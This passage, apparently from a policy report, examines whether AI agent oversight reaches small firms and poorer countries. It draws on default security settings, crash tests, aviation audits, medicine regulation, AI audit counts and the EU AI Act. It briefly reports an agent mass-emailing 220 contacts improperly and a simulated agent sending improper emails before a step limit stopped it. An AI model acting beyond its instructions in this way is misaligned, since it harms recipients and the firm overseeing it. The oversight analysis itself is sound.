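Automatic updates also protect people who do nothing, but owners have more reason to refuse them. *Herding Vulnerable Cats* (2017), a study of shared web hosting, found that fewer than 35% of the programs owners use to manage their websites were behind the latest version. The server software underneath was more often out of date. The study attributes the difference partly to automatic updating and partly to the greater risk of attack on website programs, which gives owners a reason to update them.

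Hellenthal and colleagues still found that 24% of German sites running WordPress, the most widely used of these programs, had been missing an available update for at least six months. Some owners had turned off automatic updates, and a common worry is that an update will break something. Many sites also contain other software that the main program's updates don't cover. In *Our (in)Secure Web*, Demir, Urban and colleagues tracked 246 kinds of software on 5.6 million sites and found something outdated on almost all of them.

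In a partly automatic arrangement, software prepares the update and a person accepts it. According to *2020 State of the Octoverse* (2021), a GitHub report, projects that use this method fix known flaws 1.4 times as fast as those that don't. Well-run projects are probably more likely to choose it, so the true effect may be smaller.

### Public programs that organizations must join

Britain's Cyber Essentials scheme certifies organizations that meet basic standards in five technical areas. According to DSIT, the ordinary certificate is based on a verified self-assessment, and the "Plus" version adds independent testing. In the UK government's *Cyber Essentials 10 years on*, the minister responsible said certified organizations were 92% less likely to make an insurance claim. CyberSmart's *Key takeaways from the Cyber Essentials impact evaluation report* (2024) gives an earlier figure of 80%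 fewer claims.

Neither figure shows how much the certificate itself reduces risk. An organization that applies for one probably already takes security seriously. Many certifiers also include free insurance, so some insured organizations may never have wanted a policy and may not think to claim on it. A fairer comparison would use organizations that got the certificate only because a customer or a contract required it.

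Even if the certificate caused the entire 92% reduction, it would have little effect on national claims because few organizations have one. The Record's *Trickle-down cyber economics* reports that after almost ten years, just over 31,000 of more than five million eligible organizations have the certificate, or about 0.6%. By the formula above, the scheme would cut claims across the country by less than 0.6%. A default that halved the risk and stayed on at 80% of organizations would cut them by 40%.

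National filtering services block connections to web addresses known to be malicious. If internet providers switch the filter on for all their customers, it can protect a bakery that has never heard of it. A filter that each organization has to apply for will probably miss most of those without IT staff, as Cyber Essentials does.

### Safeguards built into agents

Makers of AI agents must now choose, as Microsoft did with two-step login, whether to make protection automatic or optional. Staufer and colleagues found that business platforms generally leave guardrails optional. If Microsoft's experience is a guide, few small customers will turn them on, even when they are free.

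A safeguard can be on by default and still need a person to make it useful. The Hong Kong mailing illustrates the difference.

| Safeguard | If nobody at the firm does anything | Effect on the Hong Kong mailing | If the firm runs an open-weight model itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission prompt | Holds the action until somebody answers | Stops it only if that person checks the recipients | Stays if the agent software includes it |
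| Sandbox, a closed-off area for the agent's work | Keeps the agent away from everything outside | None, since the task needed the contacts and email | Stays if the agent software includes it |
| Log | Records actions that nobody reads | None at the time, but shows later who got the email | The firm has to store and protect it |
| Limit on spending or steps | Ends long or expensive runs | May reduce the number of emails | Stays if the agent software includes it |
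| Supplier monitoring | Looks for known kinds of abuse | Probably none, since the agent used its normal access | The developer's monitoring is gone |

A limit on steps came too late in at least one simulated run, because the agent had already sent improper emails by then.

Automatic safeguards can still be limited to customers who pay more. Microsoft's 2023 policies protected administrators' logins for every customer, but its extra check on suspicious logins was only for those on a premium plan. An agent supplier could likewise give everyone a stop button and sell detailed logs to larger customers. A small firm could then stop its agent but not find out whom the agent had written to.

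When a firm runs an open-weight model on its own computers, the supplier cannot monitor it, but some default protections may remain. The agent software can still ask for permission or confine the agent, much as WordPress can update itself on a server that its makers never see. Someone at the firm can switch these protections off, however, without the supplier noticing.

A stricter default, such as holding any message to more than 20 people until somebody approves it, could have stopped the emails to 220 people. It would also hold every lawful newsletter, and staff who approve one each week may stop reading the list. One of the owners Hennig and colleagues interviewed threw out most emails marked "very important" because they usually weren't. Two-step login takes a few seconds and rarely blocks legitimate work, which may be why so many customers leave it on. They are less likely to leave on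 an agent safeguard that often gets in the way.

Defaults can therefore supply most of the oversight features that are the same for every customer, from the list of agents to the stop control, but not a firm's own rules, such as whom its agent may write to.

However, a supplier can make customers state those rules. It could block an agent from sending email until somebody enters the permitted recipients, much as GitHub made programmers set up two-step login or lose access. GitHub's result suggests that most customers would fill in the field. But the form might protect them less than two-step login does, because a hurried office manager can enter "all contacts", whereas any working second login step protects an account.

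## Earlier technologies: whether safeguards spread as fast as the technology

Cars, airliners and medicines reached poorer countries long ago, so their history can show whether safeguards went with them. Economists distinguish a technology's adoption lag, the time between its invention and its arrival in a country, from its intensity of use, how much the country goes on to use it. A country with one telephone exchange in its capital has adopted the telephone but uses it very little. Oversight can also be adopted but little used, as when a government passes an aviation law and hires two inspectors but still inspects almost nothing.

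### Faster arrival, wider gaps in use

*An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) covers 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention, and the lag was shorter for newer technologies. A draft of the paper (Comin and Hobijn, 2008) attributes 54% of the variation in lags to differences between technologies and 18% to differences between countries.

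Comin and Mestieri (2017), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, also measured how intensively each country used a technology. They studied 25 technologies, from the spinning spindle of 1779 to the internet, in 139 countries. They inferred when a technology arrived in each country from the curve of its use over time, which rises steeply at first and then settles into a steady trend. If one country's curve is still bending when others have straightened, that country started later. Once the curves run parallel, the vertical distance between them measures the difference in intensity. The method accounts for richer countries buying more of everything, so the gap it finds is in addition to the effect of income.

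The gap in arrival times between Western and other countries narrowed. By the paper's trend lines, a technology invented in 1820 took about 37 years to reach 17 rich countries, which the paper calls Western although they include Japan, and 79 years to reach the rest. For a technology invented in 1970, the lags were about 12 and 16 years. But the gap in how much countries used a technology widened. Use outside the West fell from about 55% of the Western level for the 1820 technology to 26% for the 1970 one. The paper's average for relative use, 47%, includes the Western countries. Without them, its estimates imply about 36%.

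The trend in intensity is a poor guide to any single technology, because the date of invention explains only 11% of the variation outside the West. A newer study, *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* by Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, extended the data to 31 technologies and found that the trend has not continued, with the gap in intensity narrowing for technologies invented since 1990. But the only such technologies in its data are three generations of mobile network, measured by how many people live within range of a signal, whether or not they use it. The study puts 4G in developing countries at 135% of the rich-country level. Rich countries cover nearly everybody, so coverage in developing countries cannot be 35% higher, and the figure probably comes from the adjustment for income.

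If agents follow the pattern of earlier technologies, they will reach poor countries almost at once but be used less there than in rich ones. Poor countries would then have fewer agents to oversee, but the oversight gap would remain if they lagged even further behind in the number of people able to check agents.

### Which jobs spread

Technologies also spread slowly within a rich country. Kalyani, Bloom and colleagues (2025) found in *The diffusion of new technologies* that jobs involving a new technology take around 50 years to disperse fully across the United States. They identified 1,286 technologies from patents and traced them through 51 million job advertisements from 2010 to 2019. The geographic concentration of these jobs fell by 18.5% in a technology's first decade. AI may spread much faster. Anthropic (2026) estimated that Claude use could equalize across US states in two to five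 years.

For oversight, the kinds of jobs that spread matter more than how fast jobs spread on average. Kalyani and colleagues found that jobs using a technology spread fairly widely, while jobs in research, development and production stay near the place where it began. In the year a technology emerges, 57% of the related jobs require a college degree, and that share falls by 0.23 percentage points a year. At that rate, it would take more than a century to fall to 30%, the share of Americans who had a degree in 2015. The decline seems to come partly from standardization, which lets less educated workers use the technology, and much less from training.

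Some oversight of agents is part of using them, such as approving an agent's emails, and this work can spread as products become simpler. Designing a monitor, or finding out why one failed, is closer to development and may stay near the developers for decades.

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that skills decide which countries gain from a general-purpose technology, one that many industries can use, such as electricity. In Ding's account, a country wins by training enough ordinary engineers to use the technology across its economy, even if another country makes the most famous inventions. Historical examples include Britain's mechanics and America's mechanical engineers. Ding writes about economic power, but the argument also applies to oversight, because a few excellent AI researchers in a capital city cannot check what agents do in thousands of clinics and shops. It applies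 less well to safeguards that work without an engineer on site.

### Cars: the same model with and without the safeguard

Safeguards such as airbags spread with cars only if manufacturers fit them. Global NCAP, a charity program that crash-tests cars, crashed a new 2019 Nissan pickup sold in Africa into a second-hand 2015 version made in Europe. The European car earned four stars for protecting its adult occupants and the African one earned none, according to Motoring Research's *Crash test highlights vehicle safety ‘double standard’*.

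A similar test by the program compared Hyundai's cheapest sedans in Mexico and the United States. RoadSafe's *Global NCAP’s Car to Car Test Demonstrates Zero Star Double Standard* reports that the American car had six airbags and electronic stability control, which brakes individual wheels to stop a skid, while the Mexican car had two airbags. The EU has required stability control on all new cars since 2014, yet Global NCAP's *Hyundai falls short with zero star result in Africa* describes a later Hyundai that did not include it as standard.

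Cars with the same listed safety features can still differ in how well they protect people. The tester Alejandro Furas told Cape Argus (2024) that cars from the same plant can look identical but have different airbags, or airbags that inflate at different moments. In a 2018 test of the Nissan pickup sold in South Africa, the body performed so badly that the airbags were of little use.

Publishing crash-test results gives manufacturers a reason to improve. Global NCAP reported in 2026 that the Toyota Starlet had risen from zero stars to four, although one example doesn't establish how often publicity works. Test results can also mislead buyers when they come from another market. Chery promoted a car in South Africa with foreign results, although the version sold there earned two stars. Global NCAP objected that its ratings are "market specific".

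Africa has 27 road deaths per 100,000 people, compared with nine in Europe (Business Report, 2026). Differences in vehicle safety equipment explain only part of the gap. Roads, speeding and emergency care also differ, and many of the people killed are pedestrians, whom airbags don't protect.

Exports of used cars bring some built-in safety to poorer countries. Europe, the United States and Japan exported about 14 million used cars, vans and minibuses between 2015 and 2018, some 80% of them to low- and middle-income countries, according to UN Geneva's *Exported used cars ‘dumped’ on developing nations, driving up pollution, UN warns* (2020). The Nissan test suggests that a buyer may be safer in a used European car than in a new car built for the African market.

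But brakes and tires wear out, and many of the exported vehicles would fail a roadworthiness test in the country they came from, according to *Used Vehicles and The Environment*, a report by the UN Environment Programme. About two-thirds of the 146 countries in the report had weak or very weak rules on importing used vehicles. Many governments do not know how many used vehicles they receive. Baskin (2026) describes large discrepancies between the records of exporting and importing countries.

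A country can rely on inspections done abroad for the cars it imports. Kenya refuses most cars more than eight years old and requires an inspection before shipment, so staff in Japan do much of the checking. Kenya still needs port officials to turn away cars without the right papers.

### Aviation: safety as a condition of landing

A country that neglects car safety mostly endangers its own residents, but an unsafe airline also endangers people in the countries it flies to, and those countries can refuse to let it land. Since 1992 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has assessed whether foreign authorities oversee their airlines to international standards. If an authority fails, the airlines it oversees cannot add flights to the United States. The EU has published a list of banned airlines since 2006 and sometimes bans all of a country's airlines.

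The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, has audited national aviation authorities since 1999. Auditors ask each authority a long list of questions and calculate the share it answers satisfactorily. The worldwide average is close to 70%. Countries tend to do well on legislation and worst on having qualified technical staff, monitoring airlines and getting known problems fixed. In the economists' terms, most countries have adopted aviation oversight, and they differ most in how intensively they practice it.

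Losing access can force a government to act, but building oversight capacity takes years. In 2015 ICAO publicly warned Thailand because its aviation authority had certified airlines without checking them properly, and the FAA downgraded the country's safety rating that December. Thailand set up a new authority and re-examined its airlines. ICAO withdrew the warning in 2017, but the FAA did not restore Thailand's rating until 2025. Six small states in the Eastern Caribbean reduced the fixed cost of oversight by sharing one authority.

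Accident rates still vary widely by region. The International Air Transport Association (IATA), the airlines' trade body, counted ten accidents in Africa in 2024, or 10.6 per million flights, compared with 1.1 worldwide. Because the region had fewer than a million flights that year, its underlying rate could be anywhere from about 5 to 19, but even 5 would be more than four times the world average. Weak oversight is one likely cause, along with older aircraft and poorer runways.

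IATA also audits airlines. In 2024, airlines on its audit register had 0.92 accidents per million flights, compared with 1.70 for other airlines. Well-run airlines are more likely to seek the audit, so the difference overstates the audit's effect. The threat of losing foreign landing rights also doesn't apply to airlines that fly only within their own country.

Airliners also carry built-in safeguards, and countries rarely assess those for themselves. The regulator in the manufacturer's country certifies the design, and most others accept its decision. This usually gives small countries access to expertise they couldn't afford, but it also spreads the regulator's mistakes. The FAA approved Boeing's 737 MAX with software that could push the nose down because of one faulty sensor. Two of the aircraft crashed, in Indonesia in 2018 and Ethiopia in 2019, killing 346 people. After the second crash,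 China and Ethiopia grounded the model two days before the FAA did. Each had an authority with the power to stop flights, so they could act without having found the flaw.

### Medicines: relying on another country's approval

Patients cannot tell by looking at a pill whether it contains the right dose. The World Health Organization estimated in 2017 that about one in ten medical products in low- and middle-income countries was substandard or fake. The samples behind that estimate were not random, so the true share could be quite different.

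WHO rates national medicines regulators on a scale from 1 to 4, where level 3 means a stable, well-functioning system. About 70% of countries fall below that level. Tanzania became the first African country to reach it, in 2018, and eight had done so by the end of 2024. At that average pace, the remaining African countries would take almost 40 years to reach it, though three of the eight did so in 2024.

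Many countries use a shortcut called reliance, in which the national regulator gives weight to another regulator's assessment of a medicine but remains responsible for the decision. WHO has made this easier since 2001 by assessing medicines for HIV, tuberculosis and malaria. Under one procedure, it shares its full assessment confidentially with a national regulator, which aims to decide within 90 days. The Global Fund, which pays for much of the treatment for these diseases in poor countries, buys such medicines only if WHO or a strict national regulator has approved them. A manufacturer that wants the contract therefore has to meet the standard, even if the patients live in a country with hardly any inspectors.

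A country that relies on another regulator's approval of a medicine cannot know from that approval whether the bottles that arrive match the approved product. In 2022 about 70 children in the Gambia died of kidney injury in an outbreak that investigators linked to imported Indian cough syrups. WHO's tests found toxic industrial solvents in the syrups, although India's government disputed the link. The Gambia had no laboratory that could test medicines and had to send samples abroad, so it learned of the contamination only after children had died.

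### What agents have in common with these products

| What carried safety across borders | Cars | Aviation | Medicines | AI agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A built-in part | Airbags and stability control, if the maker fits them | Warning systems in the cockpit | Correct dose from the factory | Safety training, permission prompts and stop controls |
| A condition of access | Age limits and inspection before import | Landing rights | Purchasing rules of large funders | Developers and platforms can cut customers off, but no general rule makes customers show that they can oversee an agent |
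| A trusted foreign regulator | Some countries accept foreign test standards | Design approval in the maker's country | WHO or another national regulator | Shared tests and guidance, but no widely accepted approval |
| Local inspectors | Roadworthiness checks | Staff who license and inspect airlines | Port checks and laboratories | Very few |

AI agents have more built-in safeguards than other kinds, and in one respect these spread more evenly than those in cars. A firm in Nairobi that subscribes to a leading model generally gets the same model as a firm in New York, because making a less safe regional version would save the developer little. Protection can still differ because suppliers may build on cheaper models or reserve detailed logs for premium customers, and because some safeguards work less well in languages other than English. A good result on an English safety test may therefore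 not hold when a customer uses the agent in Telugu, a weakness it shares with Chery's foreign crash ratings.

Access conditions could do more than they do now. A cloud platform could refuse to run an agent that sends messages until the customer names somebody to respond to its alarms. Banks and payment companies could require the same before letting agents move money. These rules would reach small firms in countries with no AI inspectors, as the Global Fund's rule reaches patients. They could also shut out firms that cannot afford to comply. Thailand had a government to rebuild its authority, but a ten-person company might switch to an open-weight model instead of complying.

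The joint tests by national AI institutes could be the start of a shared assessment. A country relying on them would need to know that the agent used locally matches the one tested, including its model version, tools, permissions and language. Even then, the tests would not cover a firm's own rules for the agent, just as approving an aircraft's design does not stop an airline from sending a sound aircraft to the wrong destination.

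These arrangements for checking products and regulators across borders came long after the technology. Cars date from 1885, but the EU's law on front and side crash tests dates from 1996. ICAO began its audits 96 years after the first powered flight. Partial safeguards existed much earlier in both cases.

### Where the comparison breaks down

A government can hold a shipment of cars at a port or ground an aircraft, but an employee can start using a foreign agent from a web page in minutes. However, the developer of a hosted agent keeps a connection to its product that a carmaker usually lacks. Once it learns of a design flaw, it can repair every hosted copy within hours, including those used in countries where no one knew of the problem. Developers of open-weight models lack this connection, like a carmaker that has lost track of who owns its used cars, and anyone can copy the models without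 limit.

Agents also change too often for the usual kind of approval. If a regulator takes 90 days to assess a model and the supplier updates it every month, the approved version will be about three versions old. Each update can also invalidate the last test's results. Regulators could instead approve the supplier's process for testing and withdrawing updates. Aviation authorities already do something similar when they approve an airline's maintenance program and inspect how well the airline follows it, without signing off on every repair.

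The strongest reason to expect a different outcome is that agents, unlike cars, can do some of the supervising, for example by reading each other's logs continuously. In aviation and medicines, trained inspectors were among the slowest things to spread. If software could do most of their work, a country might acquire inspection capacity about as fast as it acquires agents. Kalyani and colleagues describe how standardization tends to open a technology to less skilled workers, and this would then apply to oversight as well.

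That depends on whether the supervising agent works where it is needed. The AI judges in the institutes' joint tests did worse in some languages than in others, so automated inspection may at first be weakest in some of the places with the fewest human inspectors. If a few developers supply both the agents and the agents that supervise them, one flaw could affect both, much as the FAA's error reached every country that relied on the FAA.

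Help from abroad may also be harder to pass on than software. Ding studied how the United States shared complex nuclear safety technology with Russia between 1994 and 2007 and concluded that the features of the technology and the way the help takes place matter, as well as the donor's motives. A monitoring agent is easy to copy, but a ministry that receives one still needs people who can tell when it is wrong and the legal power to make a company switch its agents off.

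## Audit counts and legal comparisons: what governments can oversee

To oversee agents that others run, a government needs people who can examine AI systems and laws that require someone to act on their findings. Published audits are a rough measure of how much examination takes place, and poorer countries have very few. *Open Veins of AI Auditing* (Galdon Clavell and Magaard, 2026) counts fewer than twenty published independent audits and assessments of deployed AI systems in ten years across Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, South Asia and Southeast Asia. An inventory cited in the paper lists 234 public-sector algorithms in Latin America alone.

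### How they counted

Galdon Clavell and Magaard count audits done by outsiders, either under contract (second-party) or without one (third-party). To be counted, an audit must examine a specific system that is in use or nearly so, and document findings about its training data, behavior or effects. They exclude journalism, advocacy and ratings of whole countries.

The total is approximate. The paper counts ten to fifteen audits in the strict sense but describes only eight, two of them unreleased. Three of the six published audits cover commercial face and speech recognition services in India. The other three cover hospital software in Brazil, and a teenage-pregnancy predictor and a facial recognition system in Argentina. Adding looser assessments brings the total to about twenty, mainly because a Chilean university laboratory has published summaries of its work on more than a dozen public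 systems.

Audits cover a tiny share of systems by any of these counts. Even if all three published Latin American audits concerned systems in the inventory, they would cover only 1.3% of it. The authors found no fully published audit in sub-Saharan Africa, Southeast Asia or the Caribbean.

Most unpublished audits are missing from the count. The authors know of two because their own organization, Eticas, carried them out, but they could not find another firm's confidential work. The inventory also has gaps, since the researchers who compiled it often could not tell whether a system was still running. Few of the systems are agents. Most score, match or recognize people, and a person or another program acts on the result. The count therefore shows how rarely anyone examines AI in these regions. Auditing an agent would be harder because the auditor would also need its permissions and logs.

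One of the unreleased audits examined a model that scored 3.9 million children in a Latin American country for risk. Eticas delivered the report in March 2020, and the institutions that commissioned it never released it. The model scored 0.94 on a measure of ranking where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The system raised alerts only for the riskiest 5% of children. Authorities separated about 3 in 1,000 children from their families, and the alerts caught 73% of those children. Among 1,000 children, the system would therefore flag 50, of whom about two would be separated, and miss one other separated child. A ministry that saw only the 0.94 would not know how few of the flagged children were separated or how many separated children the system missed.

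### A shortage of money or of skill

For contrast, Galdon Clavell and Magaard cite a 2024 British government study that identified 524 firms selling AI assurance, or services that check whether AI systems work as claimed. Of these firms, 84 specialized in AI assurance, and all 524 together employed more than 12,500 people. However, this compares sellers in one country with published audits in others, and rich countries may also publish few audits. New York City requires employers to have hiring algorithms audited for bias every year, yet fewer than 5% of the employers covered had published an audit, according to research the authors cite.

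One explanation for why audits are rare is that nobody has to pay for them. On this view, skilled auditors would appear if there were funded demand. All of Eticas's work in these regions was voluntarily funded by a development bank, an aid agency or a UN program. Between 2022 and 2026, Eticas assessed thirteen systems in Africa and Asia-Pacific for the German aid agency GIZ, using small teams and modest budgets, and found problems worth fixing in every one. Governments have money for AI but spend little of it on oversight. Brazil's national AI plan, for example, is worth about $4.25 billion, but at most $21 million of that, less than 0.5%, goes to oversight and governance.

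Demand has created expertise before. Clinical trial registrations tripled within two years after medical journals began requiring registration for publication in 2005, and American securities law in the 1930s led to the modern financial audit industry.

Eticas's record is good evidence that money can buy an audit, but weaker evidence that there are enough skilled auditors. The authors attribute their low costs to experience from several hundred earlier audits, which a new firm in Kampala would not have. If every funder demanded audits next year, the same few firms might do most of them at higher prices. The authors also call state capacity "the binding constraint", because a landslide warning is of little use if the state cannot get it to the village. Both claims can be true if money limits how many audits take place and staffing limits what a government can do with the results.

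The authors also have a stake in the answer, because Eticas sells audits through a commercial arm and Galdon Clavell is president of an international association of algorithmic auditors.

### What country comparisons measure

The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) compares how well 24 countries have prepared to govern advanced AI, including agents. The conference is an international organization based in Beijing, and researchers in Beijing and Cambridge led the work. They used public documents to answer 130 yes-or-no questions about each country, such as whether it has an official channel for reporting AI incidents. Based on the answers, they placed each country in one of five tiers on each of 22 indicators. The top two tiers count as "relatively stable arrangements".

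| Area | Share of ratings in the top two tiers | Least common arrangement, and how many of the 24 countries have it |
|---|---|---|
| Institutions and organization | 51% | Resources and ability to implement policy: 7 |
| Monitoring and response | 44% | Registering AI systems and auditing their activity: 6 |
| International coordination and capacity building | 41% | Sharing risk information and holding exercises across borders: 7 |
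| Verification and compliance | 36% | Reporting incidents and near misses: 6 |
| Technical safety and evaluation | 34% | Limits on permissions and deployment: 5 |
| Accountability | 27% | Oversight of data, supply chains and open-source AI: 5 |

About a third of the countries have stable arrangements for managing agents' permissions, assigning responsibility for agents and tracing what they did.

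The 13 high-income countries were much better prepared than the rest. The eight upper-middle-income countries and the three poorer ones (Egypt, Ethiopia and India) reached similar overall levels, but the poorer group was especially weak in technical evaluation and accountability. Those three do not represent well the 50 or more countries with similar incomes. The researchers chose countries partly by how much information was public, which probably left out some of the least prepared.

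Some of the difference between income groups may come from the method. The researchers recorded a "no" when they found no document, which counts against governments that publish little. France, Germany and Italy each get credit for the same EU laws. The indicator for resources does not measure how large those resources are. A country can reach the second-highest tier with a permanent body of any size, binding rules for the government's own use of AI and a training program for civil servants.

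*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) looked more closely at legal powers in jurisdictions ranging from Japan and the EU to Kenya and Peru. These "middle powers" matter as markets or rule-makers but have no company developing the most advanced models. Of the 144 public bodies with a role in governing general-purpose AI, 48% can enforce rules. Only 31 of the 144 were set up for AI, and four of those have enforcement powers, including a Kenyan office that so far exists only in a bill.

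Eleven of the twenty jurisdictions have a body that evaluates AI, but only the EU's AI Office can act on what it finds. Of 136 provisions on evaluation, only six are in binding law, and 90 let organizations assess themselves.

Schwab and colleagues recorded each body's mandate but not its staff, budget or technical ability, so an agency with two officials would look the same in their data as one with 200 engineers. The study is therefore more useful for identifying where a government lacks the power to intervene than for judging whether it could use the power it has. Wealth does not predict how ambitious a country's legal plans are. Brazil, Chile, Kenya and Nigeria have drafted some of the most demanding bills in the sample, though none has passed, while Japan relies entirely on guidance and strategy documents.

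### Whether national scores reach households and small firms

A country can have a regulator that its residents have never heard of. *From Maturity Models to Ground Truth* (Albayaydh and Flechais, 2026) examines this problem in the Cybersecurity Capacity Maturity Model, which rates a country's laws, skills and institutions in stages from "start-up" to "dynamic". Assessors base the ratings mainly on workshops with officials, companies and civil society groups. They have used the model more than 120 times in over 85 countries, and the results influence where aid money goes.

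A public awareness campaign can earn credit under the model even if no one checks how many people it reached. In earlier fieldwork in Jordan, which has a data protection law, Albayaydh found that household members and visitors were often unaware that smart devices were recording them and had no practical way to complain.

Albayaydh and Flechais then read 15 published country reports. Fourteen clearly described gaps in ordinary people's awareness, and 12 described official reporting channels that few people used or that were hard to find or reach. The problem also appeared in wealthy countries; the Swiss report, for example, warned that people might struggle to find the right authority. None of the reports, including those on Britain and Switzerland, examined who in a household controls a device and who merely lives with it.

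The check has limits. An AI model did the first round of coding, no second person coded the reports independently, and the reports date from 2015 to 2020. Both authors have worked on such national assessments, so they know the method well but are not independent of it.

The study looked at households, but British figures suggest that small firms are in a similar position. Britain is among the higher-rated countries in its sample, yet hardly any British businesses turn to the National Cyber Security Centre for information or hold a Cyber Essentials certificate. The household problem can also arise in a small firm when the owner sets up an agent and a human assistant has to deal with what it sends.

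Albayaydh and Flechais propose adding a short survey to national assessments, and a test in which researchers pose as members of the public and try to file a complaint. The same methods would work for AI agents. A researcher could ask 200 small firms whom they would contact if their agent had emailed the wrong people, then call the offices they name to see whether anyone there could help.

### What European law asks of a small deployer

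The EU's AI Act of 2024 applies most of its duties to high-risk systems, a category that includes many uses in hiring, credit scoring and public benefits. Under Article 26, an organization using such a system must assign people with the necessary competence, training and authority to oversee it. The organization must also keep any of the system's automatic logs it controls for at least six months. These duties apply to a ten-person recruitment agency as much as to a bank. Article 4 of the 2024 text requires suppliers and deployers of any AI system, high-risk or not, to see that their staff know enough about it for their work.

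An agent that emails quarterly updates to clients would probably not count as high-risk. A European firm in the Hong Kong asset manager's position would then have had no duty under Article 26 to name an overseer or keep logs, though privacy and marketing law would still have applied.

The duty to train staff took effect in February 2025, and duties for developers of general-purpose models followed that August. The duties for high-risk systems were due to take effect in August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying them, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and lending. It also proposed that governments encourage AI training instead of requiring companies to provide it. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, followed in 2026, and Schwab and colleagues list it as binding. A small firm that has read only the 2024 text could easily be preparing for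 the wrong date.

Most of the Act's allowances for small firms help those that build AI, for example through simpler technical documents and priority access to supervised testing programs. Small deployers benefit mainly from lower maximum fines. A large company that breaks the deployer rules faces a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For a small firm the limit is whichever is lower, so a firm with a turnover of €5 million would face at most €150,000. The Act also requires governments to offer small firms training and advice, which may do more for oversight than a lower fine if the firms hear about it.

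### Guidance, and who has to follow it

Much of what governments have published about agents is advice. Any firm can read the joint guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners for free, but nobody has to follow it, and a firm without a security team may never learn that it exists.

Some guidance has more force because of who issues it. In New South Wales, government agencies must use an assessment framework that covers whether an AI system can be shut down without resistance. The United Arab Emirates' central bank issues AI guidance that is formally voluntary, but a bank that ignores it risks losing its license. A Chilean expert told Schwab and colleagues that chatbots on commercial sites in Chile now identify themselves as AI after the consumer agency merely recommended it.

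Existing regulators are a promising way to oversee small firms because they already know many of the firms. A securities regulator has the 38-person asset manager on its register and could add a question about agents to its next inspection. Four in five of the bodies in Schwab and colleagues' study already had a regulatory role before they took on AI. But these regulators reach only the firms they supervise, and their rules may cover only the kinds of harm they were written for. A florist may have no such regulator, and firms might never have to report an agent's mistake that involves no fraud, data breach or service outage.

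### The case for lighter duties, and its limits

Uniform duties add fixed costs, which burden firms with few agents most. Some small firms would give up useful agents, and others would ignore the law. New York's experience suggests that many employers will not publish audits even when the law requires them, although some employers there may have concluded that the law did not cover their software. If small firms ignore a duty anyway, exempting them from it would reduce oversight only slightly.

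People who receive an agent's emails are no safer because the sender is a small firm, so it matters whether relief for small firms reduces paperwork or removes a safeguard. A small firm can do without a 40-page risk assessment, and a lower fine leaves its duties in place. But if it does not have to keep logs, it may be unable to find out afterward whom its agent contacted.

It would make more sense to base duties on what an agent can do than on a firm's size. An agent that only drafts text would need little oversight in a company of any size, while one that can send money or write to the public would need a named overseer, a log and a way to stop it. Governments could require platform suppliers to provide the log and the stop control by default, so that a small firm would supply only the part that depends on its own rules. Suppliers might raise their prices to cover the cost.

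### What the UN and the safety institutes provide

International bodies offer poorer countries research, meetings and test methods, but few people to carry out checks. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (Chesterman, 2026) cites a 2024 UN estimate that only seven states had joined all seven of the most important international AI initiatives, while a hundred had joined none. The UN has since opened its own process to all members. Its scientific panel on AI published a preliminary report in July 2026, and governments held their first global dialogue on AI governance in Geneva the same month.

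Money for building AI capacity is harder to find. The UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on building that capacity in 2024. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) describes a later report by the UN Secretary-General on funding options, all of them voluntary. Chesterman, who was principal researcher for the UN's AI advisory body, writes that at a 2024 UN summit there was "no appetite and even less money" for anything ambitious.

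Government AI safety institutes can test models, and their international network shares methods and runs joint exercises. Galdon Clavell and Magaard argue that the institutes will not fill the audit gap because their mandates cover only the dangers of the most advanced models, not systems already in use. Schwab and colleagues' findings largely support the point about systems in use. Britain's institute tests models that companies choose to submit and has no statutory mandate, and no institute in the twenty jurisdictions is responsible for detecting breaches of AI prohibitions. But the institutes' work is not limited to the dangers of the most advanced models, since the network's joint exercise tested agents for fraud and data leaks, which are everyday risks for a small deployer.

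Galdon Clavell and Magaard are also wrong to present the *International AI Safety Report* as the network's first publication and to criticize the network for the report's focus on advanced models. In their own references, they credit the report to Yoshua Bengio and colleagues and list Britain's science department as the publisher.

### Borrowing, pooling and attaching conditions

A country with few specialists can rely on foreign evaluators, as many already do for medicines. Schwab and colleagues suggest that a government could keep a database of serious AI incidents and share it with the EU's AI Office, which can demand information from developers, test their models and restrict sales in Europe. A fix to the model itself would usually reach users everywhere. But Schwab and colleagues also cite some researchers who argue that AI companies can sell the same model worldwide and give only European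 customers the full safety documents. A deployer in Lagos might then get the safer model without the instructions for overseeing it. The AI Office may also have too few staff to take on other countries' problems, and would naturally put European ones first.

Neighboring countries could share an inspection team. If ten countries of one million people each split the cost of the $5 million team in the earlier example, the cost per resident would fall from $5 to 50 cents. Each country would still need officials with the legal power to act on the team's findings. Shared tests in local languages would be a practical start. Institutions in 15 Latin American countries have built a regional language model together, and a common set of safety tests should be a smaller job. The African Union has an AI strategy for all 55 of its members, but the $60 billion fund announced in 2025 is for infrastructure,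 talent and AI companies.

Galdon Clavell and Magaard put most of their hope in funders. They want development banks and foundations to pay for AI projects only if the budget includes an independent evaluation and the contract guarantees its publication. By their estimate, about a dozen institutions provide most of the $350 million to $600 million a year for AI in development, so a few decisions could change practice in many countries. As far as they know, none of these institutions requires independent evaluation yet.

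Such a condition would have prevented the child-welfare audit from disappearing, and it could cover agents in aid-funded clinics, schools and benefit offices. It would not cover a ten-person company in Nairobi that pays for an agent with a credit card. For that company, the supplier's defaults and any regulator that already supervises it will matter more.

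## Incident records: whether resources prevent failures and whether harm spreads

Some of the best-documented agent failures of 2025 and 2026 happened at companies with far more money and staff for oversight than a small firm has, and others happened at startups. There are too few cases to tell which group fails more often, but they show what went wrong and who could repair it.

### Failures at large companies

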